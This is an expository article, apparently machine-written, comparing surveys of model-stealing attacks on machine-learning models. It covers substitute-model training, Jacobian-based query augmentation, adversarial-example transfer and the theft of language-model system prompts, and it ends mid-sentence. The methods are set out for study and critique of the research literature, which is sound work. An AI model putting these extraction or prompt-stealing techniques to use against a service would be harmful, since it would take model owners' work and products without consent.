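# Surveys of attacks and defences on machine-learning substitute models: how they classify attacker knowledge and objectives

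## Target models, substitute models and queries

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is any attack that recovers the parameters, settings or behaviour of a machine-learning model without the owner's consent. The target model is the one the attacker wants to copy or learn about. In the most common form of attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target model, collects its outputs and trains their own model, called the substitute model, on the pairs. Other attacks calculate the target model's parameters from its outputs, or infer them from physical traces such as the power use of the chip that runs it. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) traces the earliest work to 2005 but dates most of the literature from 2016 onwards.

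Most models in this literature are classifiers. A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns an input $x$, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed number of classes, such as bird species. Training sets the function's parameters, which in a neural network are mostly the weights on the connections between its units. Before training starts, the owner chooses the hyper-parameters, such as the learning rate or the strength of regularisation (a penalty on extreme parameter values), and the architecture, which is the number, type and arrangement of the network's layers. Strictly speaking, the architecture is also a set of hyper-parameters, but the 2023 survey lists it separately.

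### Why a paid interface exposes the model

An owner who sells predictions has to let strangers use the model while keeping the model itself secret. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied this problem in the cloud services available at the time. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send inputs and get predictions back.) Google let model owners charge other users for predictions, at a minimum of 50 cents per 1,000 queries. On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to rebuild a simple statistical model that recognised digits, and the copy matched the original on every input they tried. The models they attacked were ones they had trained in their own accounts.

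The owner can't prevent model stealing by giving poor answers, because honest customers are paying for good ones. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) calls stealing "generally inevitable" when the attacker has inputs similar to those the model was built for and a sufficient query budget (the largest number of queries the attacker may send). Real attackers usually have worse data and limited money.

Attackers may not need much money to copy a model. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. By comparison, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, cite $61,000 of hardware per training run for one large Google model, and add that finding a good architecture and settings often costs more than the final run. These figures are for different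 models, so the comparison is only rough.

### What a query reveals

A query is one input sent to the target model, together with the output it returns. How much the attacker learns from it depends on how detailed the output is. A neural-network classifier first computes a raw number $z_i$, called a logit, for each of its $K$ classes. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

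$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities are the confidence scores. The hard label is the class with the largest $p_i$. For one photograph, the confidence scores might be 0.6 for finch, 0.3 for wren and 0.1 for everything else, so the hard label would be "finch". An attacker can see from the scores, but not from the label, that this picture lies fairly near the border between finches and wrens.

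Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of output: the hard label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, use a coarser division that groups logits with confidence scores. They also add explanations as a separate type of output, which highlight the regions of an image that most influenced the prediction.

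Confidence scores can help even an attacker who already has correct labels. Jagielski and colleagues trained a network on a tenth of ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. When trained on ImageNet's own labels, the network had the right class among its top five guesses for 83.50% of test images. This rose to 84.81% when it was trained on a stronger target model's probabilities instead, and to 85.00% with only the top five probabilities. Some of that gain presumably came from the target model's training on a billion Instagram images, not just from the extra detail in its answers.

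Researchers also describe attackers by how much of the model they can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, while one with white-box access sees the architecture and parameters. Grey-box access covers everything in between, typically a known architecture with unknown parameters. These terms don't cover access to data, so a black-box attacker may still hold some of the target model's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that an attacker with white-box access can still steal the training hyper-parameters by working them out from the model.

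### How an attacker trains a substitute model

The basic procedure has hardly changed since 2016. The attacker collects unlabelled inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, sends each one to the target model and records the output $f(x_i)$. They then choose an architecture for the substitute model $\hat f$ and adjust its parameters until its outputs on those inputs come close to the recorded ones. The usual measure of closeness is the cross-entropy loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

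$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_i)_k \,\log \hat f(x_i)_k$$

Here $f(x_i)_k$ is the probability that the target model gives to class $k$ on input $x_i$. If the attacker sees only hard labels, they set this value to 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. The loss is the same as in ordinary training, except that the labels come from the target model instead of paid annotators, so the attacker never needs to know the true labels.

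The substitute model has to accept the same kind of input and return the same kind of output as the target model, but it does not need the same architecture. Orekondy and colleagues showed that a substitute can work well with a different architecture, and with query images that have little to do with the target model's subject. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still describes querying the target, collecting its outputs and training a substitute on them as the standard black-box setting, a decade after the first attacks on cloud services.

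An attacker with very few inputs can generate more. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that returned hard labels only. In one version of the attack they started from 100 digits that they had written by hand on a laptop trackpad. They chose a standard image-recognition architecture, had the MetaMind model label the digits, and trained a first substitute model. Then they enlarged the set. Adding random noise images had not worked, probably because noise looks nothing like digits, so they altered each existing image in the direction that most affected the substitute model's output:

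$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(J_{\hat f}(x)[f(x)]\big)$$

$J_{\hat f}(x)$ is the Jacobian of the substitute model, a table of how fast each class's output changes as each pixel changes. The attacker takes the row for the class $f(x)$ that the target model assigned, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel by a small step $\lambda$ (0.1 in this experiment) in the direction of its sign. The target model then labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the set, so six doublings turn 100 images into 6,400.

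The substitute model that started from the handwritten digits reached 67.00% accuracy on a standard test set. Another, which started from 150 images from that test set, reached 81.20% on the rest of it. The MetaMind model's accuracy was 94.97%, so both copies were poor at reading digits. Papernot and colleagues accepted this because they wanted the copies for a different purpose, which requires a different measure of success.

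Other papers call the substitute model a surrogate, knockoff, clone, student, copycat or stolen model, and the target model a victim, oracle or mentor. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), for instance, describes an attacker who trains a "clone model" on input-output pairs from a prediction API, which is the procedure described above. Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" for what later papers call fidelity, which does not measure whether a model's answers are true.

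### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true answer. For a substitute model $\hat f$ and $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the substitute model agrees with the target model, right or wrong:

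$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

This formula doesn't use true labels, so an attacker can measure fidelity on any inputs by making extra queries.

Suppose there are ten inputs with yes-or-no answers, and that the target model and the substitute model each get eight right. Both have an accuracy of 80%. If the target model is wrong on inputs 1 and 2 and the substitute model on inputs 3 and 4, they disagree on all four and agree on the other six, so fidelity is 60%. If both are wrong on inputs 1 and 2, they agree on all ten and fidelity is 100%. More generally, if the two accuracies are $a$ and $b$, fidelity can't exceed $1 - |a - b|$ or fall below $a + b - 1$. Anything between is possible, depending on how far the errors overlap. (With more than two classes, two models can also be wrong on the same input in different ways, and that counts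 as disagreement.)

Accuracy and fidelity often rise together in experiments. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of small colour photographs that was 95.75% accurate, using a training method that also learns from images the attacker never sent as queries. The substitute model reached 87.98% accuracy and 88.79% fidelity with 250 queries, and it reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity with 4,000.

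Getting the last few points of fidelity is harder, since the attacker has to reproduce the target model's mistakes, and those depend partly on chance. To measure this effect, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the same labelled pictures of clothing, varying the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The models agreed on 93.4% of test images. Fixing both sources of randomness left only small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic, yet agreement rose only to 93.7%. With neither fixed, the models agreed on 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. They conclude that even an attacker with the exact training set could not get past about 93.4%. This limit is specific to this dataset, on which the models were about 90% accurate. The same paper reports 97.61% fidelity for a substitute model that reads house numbers.

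Transferability matters to an attacker who wants to fool the target model. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration that changes a model's prediction, and most methods for making one require white-box access. The attacker has that access to the substitute model, so they make the examples there and hope that they also work on the target model. Let $x_i'$ be an altered version of $x_i$ that fools the substitute model, so that $\hat f(x_i') \neq \hat f(x_i)$. Over $N$ such examples,

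$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big)$$

The 2025 paper by Oliynyk and colleagues gives this formula with $f(x_i')$ on both sides of the inequality. That must be a slip, because a value can't differ from itself and the formula in the 2023 survey, like the one here, compares the target model's prediction on the altered input with its prediction on the original.

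Papernot and colleagues used a slightly looser definition, counting every altered image that the MetaMind model misclassified, whether or not it had first fooled the substitute model. Of the images made with their better substitute model, 84.24% transferred, compared with 78.72% of those made with the one that classified only 67% of digits correctly. The alterations were fairly large, up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second test, on traffic signs, a substitute model with 60.12% accuracy produced examples that transferred as well as or better than those from two models with 71.42% accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a weak guide to transferability, and readers can't infer the other two measures from a paper that reports only one of the three.

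### Distillation and attacks on training data

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", usually because the teacher's owner wants a model that is cheaper to run. An attacker's training step can be identical, and Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as the special case of their own set-up in which the teacher and its data are known. The attack counts as stealing because the owner has not consented. AI companies have since blurred the terms further by using "distillation attack" for the mass querying of commercial language models to train competing ones.

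Membership inference and model inversion are attacks on the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training inputs looked like.

Many attacks on training data work better with white-box access, so an attacker may first steal a model and then run the attack on the copy. Occasionally, stealing the model is enough to expose training data, because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, some kinds of model, such as kernel logistic regression, store information about training examples in the model itself.

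## How the main surveys sort the attacks

Jagielski and colleagues made the first attempt to classify model-stealing attacks by goal, in an attack paper rather than a survey. To place their own attacks among existing ones, they tabulated nine earlier papers by technique, type of target model, goal and the output the attacker receives. In 2020 Gong and colleagues grouped six attacks and six defences by features such as whether they apply to deep neural networks. Rigaki and Garcia surveyed privacy attacks on machine learning in general, including model stealing.

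Oliynyk and colleagues covered far more of the field in 2023, with over 100 papers on attacks and defences, including preprints. In June 2025, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues, classified attacks on the models that run chatbots. In August, the same six authors extended their work to all kinds of model in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. That month, Oliynyk and colleagues also published a narrower study of attacks that copy a model's behaviour. They found 97 papers on these attacks and analysed the 47 that target image classifiers.

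| Work | Papers covered | Selection rules | Sorting axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 9 earlier attack papers | No formal rules | Technique, model type, goal, output |
| Gong and colleagues, 2020 | 6 attacks and 6 defences | A small part of the field | Features such as use on deep networks |
| Oliynyk and colleagues, 2023 | Over 100 papers on attacks and defences | New attacks, new defences and comparisons; no near-duplicates, no papers that only apply a known attack | Goal, method, type of target model |
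| Zhao and colleagues, June 2025 (language models) | Over 90 works cited, including background | No rules stated | What the attacker takes: functionality, training data or prompts |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2025 (all models) | Over 260 works cited, including background | No section on selection | Attack mechanism, type of defence, computing environment |
| Oliynyk and colleagues, August 2025 | 97 behaviour-stealing papers, 47 analysed | Image classifiers only; no side channels, no papers that measure only transferability | Attacker's knowledge, query budget, success measures |

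Survey authors tend to overstate how new their schemes are. The 2023 survey had already classified both attacks and defences when Zhao and colleagues called their general survey the first unified framework for them. The Jagielski table includes linear models, decision trees and attacks that recover weights directly, but Oliynyk and colleagues describe it as limited to behaviour stealing from neural networks.

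The 2023 survey first sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants exact properties of the target, such as its parameters, or a model that behaves approximately like it. It then divides the attacks by method, from solving equations for the parameters to training a substitute model. It classifies side-channel attacks separately, by whether the attacker has software or hardware access and by which physical or software trace the attack exploits.

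Zhao and colleagues sort attacks into five classes in their general survey: query-based attacks, data-driven attacks, side-channel attacks, gradient-based attacks (which use or estimate the quantities that guide a model's training) and attacks on particular kinds of data, such as text or graphs. They present the first four as channels of information, ordered from most to least direct. On their account, attackers turn to data when query access is restricted, and to side channels when both query access and data are scarce.

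These classes overlap, because under Zhao and colleagues' definition an attacker in the data-driven class also sends queries. MAZE, an attack that trains a substitute model on synthetic inputs, appears under query-based, data-driven and gradient-based attacks. The fifth class overlaps with the other four, since someone can attack a text model through any of the channels. Readers can use the scheme as an index of techniques, but not to count the attacks of each kind.

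Some authors now use a simpler division. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of AI security as a whole, places model stealing under "Model→Model" and divides the copying of behaviour into data-based and data-free attacks. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which concerns models that process graphs, calls this the conventional way to classify attacks. The convention is fairly recent, since neither Jagielski and colleagues nor the 2023 survey used data as the main basis for classification.

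*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark published in October 2026, instead sorts attacks and defences for language models by the stage of the theft at which each operates. It compares six attacks and ten defences with matched models, query data and budgets, and finds that the ranking of the attacks depends on the success measure. This is a good reason to keep the attacker's goal as an axis of classification, because the best attack for one goal may be mediocre for another.

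### Knockoff Nets in each scheme

Knockoff Nets, the attack by Orekondy and colleagues, copies an image classifier by querying it with images that may have little to do with what it classifies. The Jagielski table lists it as a learning-based attack on a neural network, with task accuracy as the goal and probabilities as the output the target must return. The entry doesn't mention how many query images the attacker needs or where they come from, though their source is the attack's most distinctive feature.

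Oliynyk and colleagues gave the attack the same goal in 2023, under the name "level of effectiveness", and added results. With 60,000 queries, the substitute model reached 76.2% accuracy against the target model's 78.8%, or 97% of the target's accuracy. They estimate that the target model had 21 million parameters, so the attacker used about 0.003 queries per parameter. Their table has a second entry for the attack, from a different paper, with an estimated 1.2 million queries and substitutes that reached 75–97% of the target's accuracy. For lack of space, the table omits how the attacker's data differed from the original training data, so readers can't tell how much of the result depends on the choice of images.

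The general survey by Zhao and colleagues lists Knockoff Nets in several places. Under substitute-model training, it is an example of choosing queries by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which queries are most useful). It also appears under both problem-domain attacks, where the attacker's data have the same subject as the target's, and non-problem-domain attacks, where the attacker's data come from unrelated subjects. Readers learn a good deal about the techniques, but not which data each one is used with.

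Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) are more definite and classify the attack only under non-problem-domain data. They note that Orekondy and colleagues tested it with hard labels and with confidence scores, and with substitute models of the same and of a different architecture. It therefore covers four of the 24 combinations of attacker knowledge in their scheme. The scheme helps readers make fair comparisons, since two attacks are comparable only if they assume the same knowledge. But it does not include how the attacker chooses queries, so it would not distinguish an attacker who picks images at random from one who learns which images to send.

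The division into data-based and data-free attacks is less helpful here. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* defines a data-based attacker as one whose data resemble the target's training data, and a data-free attacker as one with no real data. An attacker with a large collection of unrelated photographs fits neither definition. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* covers this case by also counting a surrogate dataset as data, which makes Knockoff Nets a data-based attack, like attacks that use the original training set. These are very different threats to a model's owner, because far more people can download unrelated photographs than can get the training set.

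### Are data extraction and prompt theft model stealing?

Zhao and colleagues begin their language-model survey by defining model extraction narrowly, as an attack that aims to train a surrogate model to reproduce the target's input-output pattern. They then classify copying functionality, extracting training data and stealing prompts as model extraction. Only copying functionality fits the definition, and that class also includes attempts to recover weights or architecture, which need not involve training a model.

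They define training-data extraction as follows:

$$E(M) = \{\, d \in D_{\text{train}} : \exists\, p \in P \ \text{such that}\ \operatorname{sim}(M(p), d) > \tau \,\}$$

Here $M$ is the target model, $D_{\text{train}}$ its training set, $P$ the set of prompts the attacker sends, $\operatorname{sim}$ a similarity measure and $\tau$ a threshold. The attacker obtains the training examples that the model reproduced closely in response to at least one prompt. The formula does not include a substitute model, so an attacker who recovered a thousand email addresses this way would not gain a model that can answer queries.

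The authors argue that recovering training data still counts as model theft because the information comes directly out of the model and because the model learned from that data. The first reason is too broad, since it would make any leak from a model count as theft of the model. The second is better, because an attacker who recovered enough of the training set could train a rival model on it, though most such attacks recover only scattered examples, far too few for this. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues list model stealing, model inversion and membership inference as separate attacks on confidentiality. This lets an owner consider separately whether someone can copy the model and whether it exposes the people in its training data.

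Prompt theft is harder to dismiss. Many businesses build a product by giving someone else's language model a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' definition, the attacker looks for a prompt $\hat P$ as similar as possible to the secret prompt $P^*$, subject to the condition

$$\operatorname{sim}\big(M(\hat P, x),\, M(P^*, x)\big) > \tau \quad \text{for every test input } x$$

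This is close to a test of fidelity, except that both sides of the comparison use the same model $M$. The attacker has copied none of the language model itself. But if the target is the product, meaning the model together with its instructions, an attacker who rents the same model and adds the stolen prompt has a working copy. Prompt theft therefore fits the term "stealing behaviour" better than data extraction does, but the attacker copies the product rather than the model, and the victim may not be the company that trained the model.

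The survey's ratings of defences suggest that the three kinds of attack have little in common in practice, which gives a model's owner little reason to treat them as one threat. Zhao and colleagues rate training-data security as highly effective against data extraction, and as low or minimal against everything else. Prompt protection follows the same pattern for attacks on prompts. Only query monitoring is rated medium or higher against every attack except parameter recovery. The ratings are the authors' judgements on a four-step scale, not measurements.

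The boundary is also unclear for graph neural networks, which process networks of connected nodes, such as the members of a social network. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* describes extraction from these models as reconstructing both the connections and the model's predictions. Oliynyk and colleagues' 2023 survey includes a "link stealing" attack, in which the attacker tries to find out whether two nodes are connected. Although this is a fact about the data, they grouped the attack with those that seek a copy as effective as the target model. The same group contains an attack that imitates a microchip rather than a machine-learning model.

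### How selection shapes the counts

The 2023 survey leaves out papers that use a known stealing method only as a step towards another attack, for instance to build a substitute model for making adversarial examples. This is reasonable in a survey of methods, because such papers contribute no new way to steal a model, but it makes the survey's counts a poor guide to why people steal models.

In the survey's table of query-based attacks, 50 of the 57 papers train a substitute model. The survey codes 34 of those 50 as aiming to match the target model's effectiveness and 24 as aiming to match its predictions, including eight that aim to do both. The excluded papers are those that steal a model in order to attack it, and for that purpose agreement with the target matters most. Including them would presumably narrow the gap between the two aims, though nobody has published the count.

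The 2023 survey includes a paper with the same purpose as an earlier one if the method is new. The attack by Papernot and colleagues, for example, appears in both the 2023 survey and the 2025 paper, but the 2023 survey would leave out later papers that used the same method for the same purpose.

Oliynyk and colleagues made a similar choice in 2025 when they excluded papers that measure only transferability. Of the 47 papers they kept, 12 (about a quarter) report transferability scores, but the share must be higher among all papers that train substitute models of image classifiers. They recommended that the excluded work also measure accuracy and fidelity, since some of its methods might turn out to be good at stealing models.

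The 2025 results also depend heavily on a few kinds of image. Oliynyk and colleagues set aside the other 50 behaviour-stealing papers, on targets such as text models, recommender systems and autonomous driving, because they found them too scattered to support conclusions about evaluation. Of the 47 papers that remain, 45 used at least one of three standard collections of handwritten digits, items of clothing or small colour photographs. Even within this group, one paper can distort a tally, as when Yan and colleagues added 64 entries to a count of which architectures researchers attack on which data by training 16 target models on each of four datasets.

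Failed attacks are probably missing from all of these corpora, so a survey can currently show only how well the published attacks performed. Oliynyk and colleagues ask researchers to publish negative results and conference organisers to accept them, which would help later surveys estimate how often model stealing works.

### How reliable is the coding?

Oliynyk and colleagues worked out most of their entries from the papers' experiments, because only a small fraction of the 47 papers stated explicitly what the attacker knows and can do, and some of those ran experiments under other assumptions. Relying on the experiments is probably the best available rule, since it credits an attack only with what its inventors showed. It also means that an empty combination in the scheme is one nobody has tested, so an existing attack might still work there.

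They had to make several decisions about data that could have gone the other way:

- Researchers often split a dataset in half, train the target model on one half and give the other to the attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues call the attacker's half original data, because it comes from the same distribution.
- When supposedly unrelated data shared some classes or images with the original data, they still counted it as non-problem-domain data, since more than half of it was unrelated in every case.
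- They call an attack data-free if no real data went into training the substitute model, even if the attacker used real images to train a generator of synthetic ones.

The authors describe these rulings as suggestions and acknowledge reasonable arguments for the alternatives. When they describe their coding, they do not mention a second person who classified the same papers independently, a common check in systematic reviews.

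The first ruling departs from the definition Oliynyk and colleagues gave in 2023, when they defined original data as the data actually used to train the target model. Under that definition, the attacker's half of a split dataset would be problem-domain data, so the same experiment could change category between the two works. For example, the two works classify Papernot and colleagues' attack differently. The 2023 survey describes only one of the attack's two versions, the one that started from handwritten digits, as a case in which the attacker lacks the original data. The 2025 paper lists the attack only under original data.

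Goals are no easier to code. In the 2023 survey, the goal follows from the measure that a paper reports: accuracy means that the attacker wants a copy as effective as the target model, while fidelity or transferability means that they want matching predictions. Jagielski and colleagues had already classified some of the same papers by goal, so their entries provide a rough check. For seven of their nine papers, both sources name a goal concerned with behaviour, and they agree on four:

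| Attack | Jagielski and colleagues | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues (substitute training) | Accuracy and fidelity | Matching predictions |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Agreement on every possible input | Equal effectiveness |
| Copycat CNN | Accuracy and fidelity | Equal effectiveness |
| Papernot and colleagues | Fidelity | Matching predictions |
| Knockoff Nets | Accuracy | Equal effectiveness |
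| Pal and colleagues | Fidelity | Matching predictions |
| Milli and colleagues (substitute training) | Accuracy | Equal effectiveness |

The first three rows show the disagreements. The widest is over the attack by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which is given the most demanding behavioural goal in one table and the least demanding in the other. The disagreement over Copycat CNN, which copies image classifiers using unrelated pictures, may come from the measure used. The 2023 survey records the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the target's, and a reader could mistake that figure for a measure of fidelity.

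Oliynyk and colleagues sometimes classified an attack differently from the paper that presented it. Roberts and colleagues described their attack, which queries the target model with random noise, as a way to steal parameters. The surveyors classified it as behaviour stealing because the attacker trains a substitute and never recovers the original weights. That classification seems right. The entry for Jagielski and colleagues' paper is more puzzling. The paper contains two attacks, one that recovers weights and one that trains a substitute model, but the 2023 survey lists it only under parameter recovery. The 2025 paper includes it among the 47 that train substitutes.

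The general survey by Zhao and colleagues has more serious problems. It says that D-DAE, an attack designed to get past defences, exploits gradients that participants share while training a model together. Oliynyk and colleagues list D-DAE among the attacks that steal finished image classifiers through queries. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because an attacker who can only send queries never receives anyone's training gradients. Zhao and colleagues also mention D-DAE in a later passage on estimating gradients through queries, which is at least compatible with Oliynyk and colleagues' account.

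Zhao and colleagues' survey also miscopies two numbers, which inflates the query count of an attack by a factor of thousands. Oliynyk and colleagues reported in 2023 that one method of recovering a network's weights takes about 312 queries per parameter for a model with 210 parameters, or roughly 65,500 queries in total. Zhao and colleagues instead give $3^{12}$ queries per parameter for a model with $2^{10}$ parameters, which comes to about 544 million. Someone seems to have mistaken the last two digits of each number for an exponent. Zhao and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the method is impractical for large networks, although Oliynyk and colleagues report that the number of queries per parameter falls to about 12 for models with tens of thousands of parameters.

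## The attacker's objective

Attackers' objectives differ in how closely the copy must match the target model, and on which inputs. Jagielski and colleagues first describe exact extraction, in which the copy has the target's architecture and all of its weights. For many kinds of network, this is impossible from inputs and outputs alone. They then define three less strict goals, in order of decreasing precision.

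Different weights can produce the same function. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and a bias, then output the total $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any $c > 0$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights coming out of it therefore leaves every output unchanged. So does reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, or adding a unit that never affects the output. An attacker can't distinguish these networks by querying them, and so can at best find one of them.

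### Three degrees of copying

Functionally equivalent extraction requires agreement on every possible input, including meaningless noise:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Here $f(x)$ is the full list of probabilities, so giving the same label is not enough.

In fidelity extraction, the attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $D_F$ and a rule $S$ that is 1 if two outputs count as the same and 0 otherwise. They then try to maximise

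$$\Pr_{x \sim D_F}\big[S(\hat f(x), f(x)) = 1\big]$$

Jagielski and colleagues count two outputs as the same if their top labels match. $D_F$ might consist of ordinary photographs or of photographs altered to fool a classifier.

Task accuracy extraction uses a distribution $D_A$ of inputs with their true labels $y$. The attacker tries to maximise

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D_A}\big[\arg\max_k \hat f(x)_k = y\big]$$

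The target model only supplies labels and does not appear in this formula, so a good model from another source would serve the attacker equally well.

A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on every distribution and the same accuracy as the target. A substitute model can have perfect fidelity on one distribution without being functionally equivalent, since it may agree with the target on every photograph of a bird but disagree on noise. Perfect fidelity on the task's own inputs also guarantees the target's accuracy, but perfect fidelity on noise does not. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity, since the two models can make different mistakes.

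The three goals can't quite be ranked from weakest to strongest, because task accuracy includes doing better than the target, which a functionally equivalent copy can't do. For example, a perfect copy of a mediocre bird classifier is of little use to an attacker who wants the best one possible.

### Exact properties and behaviour

The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues covers attackers who want something other than a working copy. Under exact properties, it lists learned parameters, training hyper-parameters and architecture. Under behaviour, it lists a copy as effective as the target and a copy with consistent predictions, on either real or adversarial data. These goals line up with the earlier ones only in part:

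| Goal in the 2023 survey | Closest goal in Jagielski and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters | Functional equivalence | Different weights can give the same function |
| Training hyper-parameters | None | The attacker gets no working copy |
| Architecture | None | The attacker gets no working copy |
| Equal effectiveness | Task accuracy | Task accuracy includes beating the target |
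| Consistent predictions on real data | Fidelity on natural inputs | Little or none |
| Consistent predictions on adversarial data | Fidelity on altered inputs | An example can transfer even if the two models disagree |

Functional equivalence falls on both sides of the survey's main division. Oliynyk and colleagues define consistent predictions as $f(x) = \hat f(x)$ for any sample $x$, which puts functional equivalence under behaviour. But they place most attacks that achieve it under learned parameters, and note that a model with stolen parameters behaves identically to the original. One such attack, by Tramèr and colleagues, targets decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no conditions. The attacker varies the input to discover the conditions that lead to each leaf, or end point, of the tree. A decision tree has no weights, and Oliynyk and colleagues call it non-parametric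 and count its leaves instead. Jagielski and colleagues label the attack "functionally equivalent", which describes it better than "learned parameters" does.

Jagielski and colleagues treat the theft of hyper-parameters and architecture as a separate problem, though its results can help an attacker who wants to copy a model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) also separates hyper-parameter attacks from the goals of task accuracy and fidelity. This separation is reasonable because knowing how many layers a network has is not enough to classify a photograph. The broader scheme, which includes these attacks, is still more useful to a model's owner because, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out, an attacker may want a novel architecture to build a better model for another task.

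The last row of the table matters when there are more than two classes. Suppose both models correctly classify a picture of a stop sign, and an attacker alters the picture so that the substitute labels it a yield sign and the target labels it a speed limit sign. The attack has transferred because the target is wrong, but the picture also lowers fidelity because the models disagree. This can't happen with only two classes, because if both models change their label, they must change it to the same one.

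### Using the copy or preparing another attack

Two attackers can have the same goal for different reasons. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants the model's economic value, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to prepare another attack. Oliynyk and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same distinction. Some attackers want a copy to avoid fees or daily query limits, while others want to "open" a black-box model to use attacks that need white-box access.

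Jagielski and colleagues associate theft with accuracy and reconnaissance with fidelity. This is a reasonable first guess, but attackers doing reconnaissance need different things from the copy. Membership inference, for example, works better if the copy reproduces the target's confidence, which label agreement doesn't measure. To find out whether the model has learned unintended attributes of its inputs, an attacker has to inspect its internal representations, and for that Jagielski and colleagues recommend functional equivalence.

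The main early example of reconnaissance is the attack by Papernot and colleagues, first released in 2016. Earlier methods of making adversarial examples required either the target's internals or a large labelled training set. Papernot and colleagues needed neither. Once they had trained their substitute on images that the target had labelled, they altered images to fool it, mainly with the fast gradient sign method:

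$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, c(\hat f, x, y)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the substitute's loss on image $x$ with label $y$, and the gradient $\nabla_x c$ gives how the loss changes with each pixel. The attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, then sends the resulting image $x'$ to the target.

The digit classifier hosted by MetaMind tended to misclassify altered images as particular digits. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it classified 89% of altered 3s as 8s, and with larger alterations it classified most digits as 4s or 8s. Against models hosted by Amazon and Google, Papernot and colleagues used logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, as the substitute. The Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the altered images, and the Google model misclassified 88.94%. The researchers had created all three target models in their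 own accounts on the companies' services, and they told the companies what they had found.

At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the altered traffic-sign images fooled the substitutes more than 98.98% of the time but the target only 64.24–69.03% of the time. The gap is roughly how much the attack's success rate drops because the substitute is an imperfect copy.

Papernot and colleagues concluded from the traffic-sign experiment that accuracy and transferability are not strongly correlated, but their later results suggest otherwise. They trained nine substitutes with different architectures against one digit classifier. Accuracy ranged from 68.99% to 82.81%, and transferability from 43.48% to 75.74%. The correlation between the two is about 0.88, or 0.81 without the substitute that shared the target's architecture. Nine substitutes are a small sample, but they provide more evidence than the three in the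 traffic-sign experiment.

Transferability can still change without much change in accuracy. When Papernot and colleagues enlarged the training set in steps of 0.3 per pixel instead of 0.1, accuracy moved by no more than 3%, but transferability at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ fell from 22.35% to 10.82%. An attacker who tuned the step size for accuracy alone could easily miss the drop.

These figures also show how much a transferability score depends on the size of the alteration. With the smaller step, the score rose from 22.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to 85.22% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, although the copy was no better. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues found that the papers in their corpus that report transferability used maximum alterations from 0.01 to 0.90, and concluded that the scores can't be used to compare the attacks. An attacker's aim of "consistent predictions on adversarial data" therefore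 has no definite meaning until someone specifies the alterations.

### Why functional equivalence is hard

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks take an enormous number of queries to copy exactly. The proof hides the network's behaviour in a tiny region of the input space. For one input feature $x_i$, such as a pixel, three ReLU units can form a bump:

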